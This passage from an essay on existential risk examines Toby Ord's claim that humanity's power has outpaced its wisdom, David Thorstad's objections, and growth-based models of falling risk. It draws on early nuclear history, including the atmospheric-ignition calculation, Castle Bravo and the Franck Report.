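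Ord uses the term civilizational virtues for traits such as prudence and patience, both close to foresight, when they belong to humanity as a whole. He calls their absence civilizational vices. Later in the interview he gave a different diagnosis. If this were a "single player game", he said, the problem would not be that hard, because the player could simply develop power more carefully and invest in institutions. But if one country holds back, others may run ahead and create a similar amount of risk.

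The adolescent analogy does not fit easily with the view that humanity takes risks because separate countries cannot trust one another to hold back. A reckless 16-year-old is a single person who takes foolish risks with nobody to coordinate with. If humanity's problem were like that, uniting the world under one decision-maker would not solve it. But if the problem is distrust between countries, humanity could look reckless even though every government was careful.

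Changing one factor at a time helps to show how much depends on foresight and how much on coordination. If countries could make agreements that were sure to hold, but leaders still thought only about the next election, they would probably limit dangers that already frightened them, such as each other's missiles, but never discuss a danger forty years away. If leaders looked forty years ahead but could not trust each other's promises, they would build defences and keep watch, but any race between them would continue. Ord's remark that the single-player game would be easy assumes a player who is already careful. He explains why real countries cannot be careful almost entirely by their difficulty coordinating.

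Ord's remedies also rest on this picture. He told Andy Fitch that humanity can gain the wisdom, prudence and patience it needs only through new institutions. In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, he describes joint action by countries as "replacing a reliance on countries' altruism with a reliance on their prudence". Such an agreement requires governments that understand their own interests and can rely on each other.

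Good motives become relevant when the people at risk are not yet born. Ord suggested to Fitch that legislatures such as the US Senate could set aside seats for representatives of future generations. He also hopes people will come to see future lives as mattering as much as present ones. Living legislators would have to create and keep the reserved seats, so the proposal needs some of the concern for future people that it is meant to supply.

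### From advising against delay to supporting a ban

In 2020, Ord recommended against trying to slow technological progress because he thought the difficulty of coordination made this extremely hard for humanity to do. Very few people cared about the long-term future, and he thought that if they spent their time opposing technology, they would mostly alienate the people they needed to persuade. He said the only real way forward was to improve wisdom.

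By July 2026 Ord had taken a different position on one technology, telling Robert Wiblin in an interview that he supported a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than people, and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. His earlier advice concerned technological progress in general, so this is not a flat contradiction, but he now thinks people give up on coordination too quickly. He described how the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were scrapping bombers by sawing them in half and dragging the pieces apart where the other side's spy planes could see them. In the arms race example, this would make the chance of catching a cheat close to certain.

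He also put more weight on motives than he had before. Around 1900, he argued, many intellectuals assumed that once people could alter the heredity of future generations, everyone would do it. People now have much of that ability, and hardly anyone uses it. Ord thinks people stopped wanting to because they came to see it as wrong. The norm has some legal backing. A Chinese scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 went to prison. Genetic enhancement also offers governments little money or military advantage in the short run, whereas advanced artificial intelligence may offer a great deal of both, so a moral norm against building it would face much stronger pressure.

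### Whether a civilisation can have virtues

Calling humanity imprudent assumes that humanity is the kind of thing that can be prudent. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025), Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, asks whether it is. He begins with smaller groups. On one view, a group is honest only if most of its members are. On another, a group can have a virtue because of how it is organised, whatever its members are like. For example, scientists are often biased in favour of their own theories, but the institutions of science gradually weed out mistakes.

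Philosophers who think groups can have virtues disagree about whether motives matter. On Miranda Fricker's account, a group is virtuous only if its members commit together to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. A looser account requires only that the group reliably behaves well. Sandberg's test case, a market in which selfish traders make everyone richer, counts as virtuous on the looser account but not on Fricker's.

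The same distinction applies to vices. The two countries in the arms race each make a sensible choice and together produce a dangerous world. On the looser account, the pair is reckless although neither government is. Ord can therefore call humanity imprudent without accusing most people of imprudence, but the word then only describes a result that the payoffs explain.

Sandberg also considers the objection that history on the largest scale follows laws of economics or ecology, so that humanity no more chooses its path than a gas chooses its pressure. He replies, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it, and that a few people's ideas can change the whole world. The outcome of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, depended on who attended and on chance events there.

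He is more doubtful about whether humanity can yet govern itself. An autonomous agent controls its actions by reflecting on its reasons, and he calls humanity's present capacity to do so "questionable" because humanity consists of states with no authority above them. He takes treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as evidence that this capacity may be growing. He concludes that a civilisation could in principle have virtues, and perhaps will.

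If that is right, humanity today is more like a crowd of adolescents than a single one. Ord leaves room for this. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he says that readers may treat civilizational virtues "simply as a useful way of diagnosing important weakness in our character". Sandberg warns that the obvious cure, a world order with one supreme decision-maker, might reduce risk very well and still be "a profoundly unvirtuous state". If it became a permanent tyranny, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, so it has dangers that a treaty between many parties does not.

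### Whether wisdom has lagged

Ord's own history gives some reason to doubt that wisdom has barely grown. In the same chapter he reports that moral thinking has improved substantially. Over the past few centuries people have come to recognise the rights of women, children, the poor, foreigners and minorities, and have become less willing to accept violence. In the last sixty years their moral concern has extended to the environment and animal welfare. He also reports that more than eight in ten people can now read and write, up from one in ten before the Industrial Revolution. If wisdom means good motives, it seems to have grown a good deal.

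On Ord's account, cooperation made humans powerful, and it expanded from bands of dozens to states of many millions. But people learned to cooperate within states much faster than between them, a complaint Russell had already made in 1924. Greater cooperation within each state even raises the danger, because only a well-organised state can build a nuclear arsenal.

A deeper difficulty is that power and wisdom have no common unit. Nuclear explosions can be measured in megatons and economic output in dollars, but no scale measures prudence, so nobody can compare how fast power and wisdom have grown. Inferring from the rising risk that wisdom has lagged would make Ord's explanation circular, since the lag is supposed to explain the risk.

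Spending is a partial measure of how seriously humanity takes these risks. Ord told Fitch that a more mature humanity would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as into developing them. *The New York Review of Books* reports that the world spends less than a thousandth of one percent of its output on preventing technological self-destruction, which is under a hundredth of what it spends on ice cream. The figure is good evidence of neglect, but not of whether the neglect is getting worse. Spending figures also miss some of the most useful measures, such as requiring another officer's consent, because they cost almost nothing.

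Nuclear weapons are the best place to look for a trend, because they have existed for longest. Most of Ord's 1 in 100 for the twentieth century presumably came from nuclear war, and he puts the nuclear risk in this century at 1 in 1,000. By his estimates, the danger has fallen perhaps tenfold in the eighty years that people have had these weapons. Treaties explain some of the fall, since stockpiles shrank after 1986. But the end of the Cold War also lowered the risk, and it had many other causes. Part of the fall also reflects a judgement that a war fought with today's arsenals probably could not cause extinction.

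The improvement may not last. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the war in Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to conflict. He expected stockpiles to grow again once the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired, as it was due to do in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had also withdrawn. The word "falteringly" fits this record well, but "if at all" seems too strong.

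The Covid-19 pandemic changed Ord's mind about his claim in *The Precipice* that people would unite against a clear and present danger. They did at first, but within months the response had split along existing national and political lines. Many biosecurity specialists had expected a burst of spending on defences against future pandemics, but Ord found the spending disappointingly weak in Britain and weaker still in the United States. Researchers, however, produced several vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected the first to take at least two. Technical ability improved greatly during the crisis while preparation for the next one hardly improved. Ord's argument predicts this pattern, though the pandemic is only one case.

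### Who "humanity" is

Describing humanity as immature also hides differences between people. Luke Kemp, a prominent critic on this point who studies societal collapse, argued with Carla Zoe Cremer in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group dominates the study of existential risk. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he blames much of the danger on a few powerful states and companies. If he is right, it is misleading to say that humanity endangers itself, since many people, such as a farmer in Malawi, have no nuclear weapons and no say over those who do.

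Ord supplies some of the evidence for this objection. He describes nuclear weapons as controlled by "a handful of powerful actors", whereas climate change results from the combined small effects of everybody's choices. He expects most new threats to resemble nuclear weapons in this respect. In his account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, perhaps half a dozen men made the decisions that mattered.

The objection affects both who is to blame and what the remedy should be. Someone who thinks humanity is unwise may try to educate the public, but that would have made no difference aboard B-59. People who blame a few actors instead will want to make them accountable to those they endanger, or to take the dangerous technology away from them.

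The best reply is that replacing the few would not remove the pressures on them. New leaders of governments in an arms race, or of rival companies, would face the same incentives as the old ones. This reply is strongest where competition drives the danger, and weaker where leaders act in secret or gain privately from a risk that others bear, because public scrutiny could then change what they do. The American public could not object to a plan to invade Cuba that did not account for the 158 nuclear warheads there, because neither the public nor the government knew about them, and the Soviet public had no way to object to sending them.

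A second reply accepts more of Kemp's point. Billions of people would lose everything in an existential catastrophe and gain little from the gambles that might cause one. If they cannot restrain a few governments and companies, that is also a coordination failure, because each person who campaigns or votes on the issue gives up time and effort while everybody shares the benefit. On this reading, Ord's diagnosis still holds, but the missing coordination includes ordinary people's ability to control those in power, as well as powerful states' ability to agree with one another.

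## David Thorstad's challenge: could wisdom grow enough?

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will come through its dangerous period and stay safe afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) asks what reason they give for expecting this. New technology has raised the risk so far, and future technology will be more powerful still, so without further argument one might expect the risk to keep rising. Sagan and Ord appeal to growing wisdom. Thorstad objects that neither explains much about what becoming wise involves, why anyone should expect a dramatic increase in it, or how it would cut the risk sharply and soon.

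Splitting wisdom into knowledge, foresight, coordination and good motives helps explain what wisdom is. The rest of Thorstad's complaint is about the forecast that wisdom will grow enough. Someone could agree with Sagan that the danger comes from power outpacing wisdom and still doubt that wisdom will catch up. Sagan wrote only that "we will surely destroy ourselves" if power keeps growing without wisdom, which could be true even if wisdom never comes.

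### How far the risk would have to fall

Thorstad shows how much depends on the forecast by calculating the value of making the world safer now. He first assumes that the risk never changes. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which at a risk of 20% equals the value of four centuries.

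Suppose that people cut this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f*. They raise the chance of surviving the century by *fr*, and survivors can expect 1/*r* centuries, counting this one, so the cut is worth *f* times *v*, the value of one century. This doesn't depend on *r*. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because when the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter. An action that lowers only this century's risk can therefore be worth at most one century of life.

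The picture changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops for good to a lower level, *s*. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than *fv*. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future.

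Suppose the risk is 20% per century, the dangerous period lasts two centuries, and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The benefit during the dangerous centuries is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036 of a century. The action also raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points. Since humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. If the later risk is 1% per century, the safe future lasts 99 centuries on average, so the higher chance of reaching it adds 1.6% of 99, or 1.58 centuries. The total benefit is about 1.6 centuries.

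| Later risk per century | Fall from 20% | Value if the danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20-fold | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200-fold | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 2,000-fold | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(A sentence in the penultimate draft of the paper attaches the 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

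To explain the right-hand columns, Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on survival. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might as well enjoy the time left. Ord expects the dangerous period to last a few centuries at most, which puts him towards the left of the table, but the difficulty for his view is that the risk must fall very low afterwards.

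### Joining nations together

Nick Bostrom has suggested that an optimist might expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this reasonable but replies that such trends are moderate and familiar, and far too weak to cut existential risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He then takes up two of Ord's civilizational virtues, unity and patience.

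Thorstad argues that uniting humanity could make safety at most twenty times as important, which is orders of magnitude less than the argument he is challenging requires. A nation that looks after only its own people counts only their share of the loss from a global catastrophe, whereas a united humanity would count everyone's. For a nation with 5% of the world's population, unity would therefore multiply the stake in safety by twenty, and for India or China by less than seven.

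The bound is too low for smaller countries. Only India and China have at least 5% of the world's people. Russia has under 2%, so unity would multiply its stake by more than fifty. For North Korea, the figure is about three hundred. Even a correct bound would measure only how much more a united humanity would care about safety, and would leave out the fact that it would no longer have a rival.

A small change to the payoffs in the arms race example shows the difference. Suppose that if only one country builds, it gains 10 points and the other loses 10, and that if both build, neither gains an edge. Each arsenal also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both countries. Each government counts that catastrophe as a loss of 400 points, so every arsenal reduces each country's expected payoff by 0.4 points. In the last column of the table, the loss from catastrophe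 is twenty times as large.

| | Ordinary stake in safety | Twentyfold stake |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| A builds, B limits | A 9.6, B −10.4 | A 2, B −18 |
| A limits, B builds | A −10.4, B 9.6 | A −18, B 2 |
| Both build | A −0.8, B −0.8 | A −16, B −16 |

At the ordinary stake, A does 9.6 points better by building, whatever B does. With a stake twenty times as large, A still does 2 points better by building, so both governments still race, even though they now think the race is twenty times as bad. They would stop only if the stake rose to more than 25 times its ordinary size.

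An agreement that both sides can verify and enforce works even at the ordinary stake. Neither country can then build alone, so they choose between both limiting, which gives each 0, and both building, which gives each −0.8. They would limit even if they cared very little about the catastrophe. The risk from the two arsenals would fall from 0.2% to zero without anyone caring more about safety.

So the twentyfold bound does not limit what coordination can achieve, but coordination would end the time of perils only if the agreement lasted. Suppose the risk is 20% in any century when the agreement has lapsed and zero in all others. To keep the average at 0.01%, the agreement could lapse in only one century out of 2,000. The oldest nuclear arms-control treaties are little more than sixty years old. A treaty between governments would also do less to restrain a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had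 no interest in limits.

### Becoming more patient

Thorstad grants that reforms such as commissioners for future generations can make a political system more patient, and that some such reforms have helped with climate policy. But he doubts that they could get a largely impatient population to make great sacrifices for the distant future, and he expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

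The lower the risk already is, the more patience it takes to reduce it further. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is right, even a government that cared only about people now alive would have good reason to spend heavily on preventing a catastrophe this century. At a risk of 0.1% per century, a person with forty years left has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying in one. Self-interest might therefore drive the early part of the fall in risk, but the last part, from which most of the value in Thorstad's table comes, would depend much more on caring about people not yet born.

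Danger may also make people less patient. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, include the chance of extinction in the rate at which people discount the future, so a greater threat reduces the incentive to invest in removing it. The effect is probably small at the risks discussed here. A risk of 20% per century adds about 0.2 percentage points to an annual discount rate that economists often set at 2%.

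### Buying safety with wealth

Risk might fall without any growth in wisdom. Sagan hoped that settling other planets would protect humanity, but Thorstad points out that this mainly guards against natural disasters, and Ord puts the existential risk from those at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad takes the argument from economic growth more seriously and considers it among the best for a time of perils.

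The argument began with a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who proposed that humanity has become advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Economists had already described a similar pattern for pollution, the environmental Kuznets curve, in which damage rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to spend on reducing it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) rebuilt the argument around a simpler model.

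In their model, technology, *A*, grows by 2% a year and limits how much society can consume. A planner chooses what share of this maximum to consume, *x*, and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. The chance of catastrophe in any year is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. In their worked example, α is 1 and β is 2, so if technology doubles and society takes no precautions, the risk doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption at the old level, *x* halves, which cuts the doubled risk to a quarter, or half its original level.

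Early on, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and every bit of consumption matters to them, and the risk rises along with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their lives are worth more, so the planner eventually starts to give up consumption for safety. Whether this happens fast enough depends on a number, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the worth of their next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to about 35% of its earlier value if γ is 1.5, a common estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever if γ is greater than 1, and no chance otherwise.

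Their example starts in 1949 and puts today's risk at about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks around the middle of this century at a little under 0.2% a year and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. In the long run the risk falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes nearly six centuries to fall tenfold. Thorstad's table assumes that the risk drops suddenly to a fixed level, which still makes catastrophe certain eventually. In their model the risk keeps falling, and even this slow decline is enough to keep the total risk over all time below 100%.

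The planner does not have to care much about the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discount welfare at 2% a year, so welfare a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as welfare today. They find that a permanent proportional increase in technology affects safety policy much as a proportional cut in this discount rate would. Growth could therefore have some of the effect on safety policy that Thorstad doubts patience can have.

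But the planner knows exactly how the risk depends on technology and precautions, acts on it in time, and has no rivals. Wealth therefore replaces only one part of wisdom, good motives towards the future, because the planner has knowledge, foresight and coordination from the start.

The model can also test the twentyfold argument for a planner without rivals. In the worked example, once precautions have begun, multiplying the value the planner places on the future by twenty cuts the risk about elevenfold, so a risk of 20% per century would fall to about 2%. Thorstad is therefore right that greater concern alone would not be enough, at least at these settings.

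### Doubts about the growth argument

Thorstad raised his doubts about the 2020 version, in which consumption drives the risk. He thinks this assumption fits climate change but not engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence, where the danger grows with technology. The online commentary *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* defends the assumption on the ground that ideas in research papers do no direct damage until somebody uses them. In the 2024 version, technology raises the risk unless people pay to reduce it, which largely avoids the dispute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism.

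Another of his doubts still applies. Shifting effort into safety may not reduce the risk much, and research into protection can itself be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection. In the 2024 model, this means doubting that β is greater than α. If it is not, holding consumption steady while technology advances no longer lowers the risk, and humanity can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. In 2020 Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe might be impossible to avert if the risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research fell rapidly.

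Thorstad's most damaging doubt is that real governments may never choose what the ideal planner would, because safety benefits every country and each would rather leave the cost to others. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter applied the point to war, arguing that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. In the arms race, getting richer raises what each country would lose in a catastrophe, but also what it would lose by being conquered, so countries may still have reason to build the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

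They also distinguish the risk from existing technologies, such as nuclear arsenals, from the risk of developing new ones. Stopping all progress would avoid new dangers but leave humanity living with the old ones indefinitely. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), took this as a case against slowing down in general. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more guarded in a passage the newsletter quotes. If doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger they pose, faster growth makes that danger worse, and there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to go. The 2024 version wasn't a case against regulation either, because in that version growth helps mainly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

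### Replies that rely on uncertainty

Other critics think Thorstad asks for too much certainty. In May 2025, Mathers was still asking whether anyone had a good general answer to Thorstad (*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*). In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied to a related paper by defending the argument from the sheer number of future people, which could be something like 10^52.

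*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply, gives a more detailed argument. Some dangers come only once. If humanity survives the arrival of artificial intelligence far more capable than people, that risk may not recur every century as the risk of nuclear war does. Nobody knows the true level of the lasting risks, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average estimate of risk suggests. The British government's 2006 review of climate economics, led by Nicholas Stern, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which gives humanity a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, the chance is 61%. Someone who finds the two rates equally believable should put the chance at about 31%, whereas using the average of the two rates would give only 6%.

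The same reply puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. Applied to Thorstad's table, a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries makes the action worth about eight centuries, even if the risk otherwise stays at 20% forever. That is eighty times its value without that chance, and a lower later risk would raise it further. When a commenter asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the action is worth less than one century, so this reply still needs some reason to expect lasting safety.

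## The first nuclear weapons: two calculations and a failed agreement

The first decade of nuclear weapons gives some support to Thorstad's doubts about how fast wisdom can grow. Physicists answered one frightening question correctly but got a similar one wrong, with harmful results. Governments received an accurate warning of an arms race before the first bomb exploded, but could not agree on how to prevent it.

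### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first bombs, gathered a few physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller, who later opposed Sagan over asteroids, pointed out that nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, and that two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. Nuclei normally repel each other too strongly to touch, but at a high enough temperature they collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion. If a bomb heated some air that much, the fusing nitrogen might heat the air around it, and the fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

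Fusion in the hot air adds energy, which the nuclei share with the electrons around them. Fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus, and air is transparent enough for most of those X-rays to escape. If the X-rays carry off energy faster than fusion supplies it, the air cools and the burning stops.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, finished in August 1946. Physicists had made rougher versions before the first test a year earlier. The three expressed the result as a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy gained, so the burning could spread only if the factor fell below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed something close to the worst, that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear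 Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that even then the energy losses would "always overcompensate" the gains. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the inside of an atomic bomb.

No bomb of the time could have come near the conditions in which the narrow safety factor of 1.6 applies. A bomb would have had to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature. This much air contains about 5 × 10^28 nuclei, and heating the nuclei alone would take about 1.2 × 10^17 joules, the energy of nearly 30 megatons of TNT. The first bomb released less than 0.03 megatons. In a hot region that large, escaping X-rays would also gain energy from the electrons, which would cool the air even faster.

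Konopinski and his colleagues left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also noted that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the chance of catastrophe probably did not come from a calculation. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, described the scare to the novelist Pearl Buck for a magazine article in 1959. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports Buck's account that Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.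 Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives Buck's figure as one in three million, a ninth as large.

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce either number, since Konopinski and his colleagues never estimated a probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still believes that Compton said it, because Compton never corrected Buck in print. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton had described a stricter rule with no number in it, under which nobody should make a bomb unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

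Compton's figure is a strikingly high risk to accept. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. Kent calculated that a limit consistent with official policy on radiation hazards would be about 1 in 10^15 per year, three billion times lower.

Even when physicists believe that something is impossible, it can make sense to give it a probability, because they may be mistaken. *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, explains how. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is 1 in 100, the total risk is at least 1 in 100,000, however reassuring the argument is. That is more than three times Compton's limit. Bethe would not have accepted this reasoning for the atmosphere. He wrote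 in the 1970s that ignition was simply impossible, although soon after the war, according to Time, he had told a Senate committee only that it "seems extremely unlikely".

Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race. According to Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer still pressed on in 1942 because they feared a German bomb, and they tried to measure the risk as they went. When the first test took place on 16 July 1945, Germany had been out of the war for ten weeks. Any physicist who still had doubts could have asked for a delay, but few did have them. Bethe told Horgan that during the test it never occurred to him that the atmosphere might catch fire.

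The one-at-a-time test gives an odd result for this episode. As far as anyone now knows, the bomb could not have ignited the air, so more wisdom could not have lowered that danger, and the calculation only reduced the physicists' uncertainty about it.

If Teller's fear had been justified, though, knowing that would have been almost enough to prevent the disaster. A bomb that burns the atmosphere is useless to the country that builds it, so governments that understood this would have had no reason to race. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that even Hitler disliked the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. A treaty would have been needed only to guard against a ruler who wanted destruction for its own sake.

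### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb released 15. It remains the largest explosion the United States has set off.

The error concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits when a neutron hits it and produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium, releasing much of the bomb's energy. The other 60% was lithium-7. The designers treated it as inert because they assumed that a lithium-7 nucleus would absorb a neutron and decay almost a second later, long after the explosion was over.

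But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore produced far more tritium than its designers had planned for, and more neutrons. The extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel, which increased both the yield and the radioactive debris.

Within hours, white ash was falling on Rongelap, an atoll about 150 kilometres to the east, and children played in it. American ships evacuated nearly 240 islanders, taking the people of Rongelap about two days after the test and the people of Utirik, further east, a day later. Many from Rongelap had burns, hair loss and radiation sickness, and most of the island's small children developed thyroid growths in later decades. The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 of the crew fell ill, and the radio operator,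 Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

Castle Bravo was never an existential risk, but it was a failure of knowledge in the same branch of physics as the ignition question. Laboratories already had sources of fast neutrons, so an experiment on lithium-7 could probably have revealed the extra tritium beforehand. But knowing the right yield would not have been enough to protect the people of Rongelap, who received a dose of about 1.9 gray. If fallout rises in proportion to yield, the 6-megaton explosion the designers expected would have given them about 0.8 gray in the same winds, which is still harmful.

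Foresight would have helped the islanders more. The night before the test, forecasters warned that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. They could have waited, or moved the islanders first, as the Navy had moved the people of Rongelap before the Bikini tests of 1946. Better motives would probably have helped as much, since it is hard to imagine the commanders taking this chance with an American town downwind.

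In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, partly because Castle Bravo had made the public angry about fallout. The same coordination ten years earlier would have prevented the accident, even if nobody had learned more about lithium.

### Why one calculation held and the other failed

In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the physicists got one of the two calculations right and the other wrong. He thinks this record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't conclude that the atmosphere had a 50% chance of burning.

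The two calculations had different aims. The physicists wanted to know whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere at all, so wherever they were ignorant they could choose the most dangerous assumption and see whether the air still cooled. The designers of the hydrogen bomb wanted the most likely yield, so they used their best guess for the contribution of lithium-7, which was zero.

Suppose they had also calculated a worst case, in which lithium-7 supplied tritium as readily as lithium-6. Since lithium-6 made up only 40% of the lithium, this would have multiplied the useful fuel by 2.5. If the yield rose in proportion, it would have been 15 megatons. This matches the actual yield partly by luck, because yield is not simply proportional to the amount of fuel, but even a crude upper limit like this would have justified a much larger danger zone.

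Assuming the worst protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. The designers of Castle Bravo considered lithium-7 but overlooked one of its reactions. Konopinski and his colleagues could have overlooked something too, which is why they asked for more work. Designers could correct the lithium error before the next test, but nobody would have survived to correct the earlier calculation if the atmosphere had ignited.

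It also matters who checked the calculations. Members of the bomb project judged both questions in secret. Kent proposes that societies decide in advance how much risk of catastrophe they will accept, and that people with no stake in an experiment help assess it. This would have been hard to arrange in wartime, but by 1954 the United States had plenty of physicists outside the weapons laboratories. An outside panel might not have noticed the reaction missing from the calculation, but it would have had less reason to hurry when the winds turned.

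### The Franck Report

In June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, seven scientists at Compton's laboratory sent a report to the American secretary of war. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany. They argued that secrecy could not preserve the American lead, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and that buying up the world's uranium could not preserve it either. They expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb, and thought other countries might need only three or four years to catch up.

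The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, had thought the Soviets might need twenty years.

Franck's group wanted to prevent the race through international control. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust this required, so they proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. A few days later, a panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

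The scientists who saw the danger had no power to act on it, and acting might not have changed much. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had been getting reports on the bomb from his spies for years, although Franck's group wrote as if he would first learn of it from its use or demonstration. He already had a small nuclear programme, which he greatly expanded two weeks after Hiroshima. A demonstration in the desert would have shown him just as clearly as the attack did that the weapon worked, and given him much the same reason to want one. So the recommendation does poorly in the one-at-a-time test as a way of preventing the arms race, although it might have spared the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

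In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb existed, so that talks on control could begin while neither side had anything to give up. Churchill distrusted him, and the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret. According to Nautilus, when someone asked Oppenheimer in 1965 about talks with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they should have happened "the day after Trinity", the first nuclear test. Franck's group had put the start of the arms race at almost the same time.

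### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

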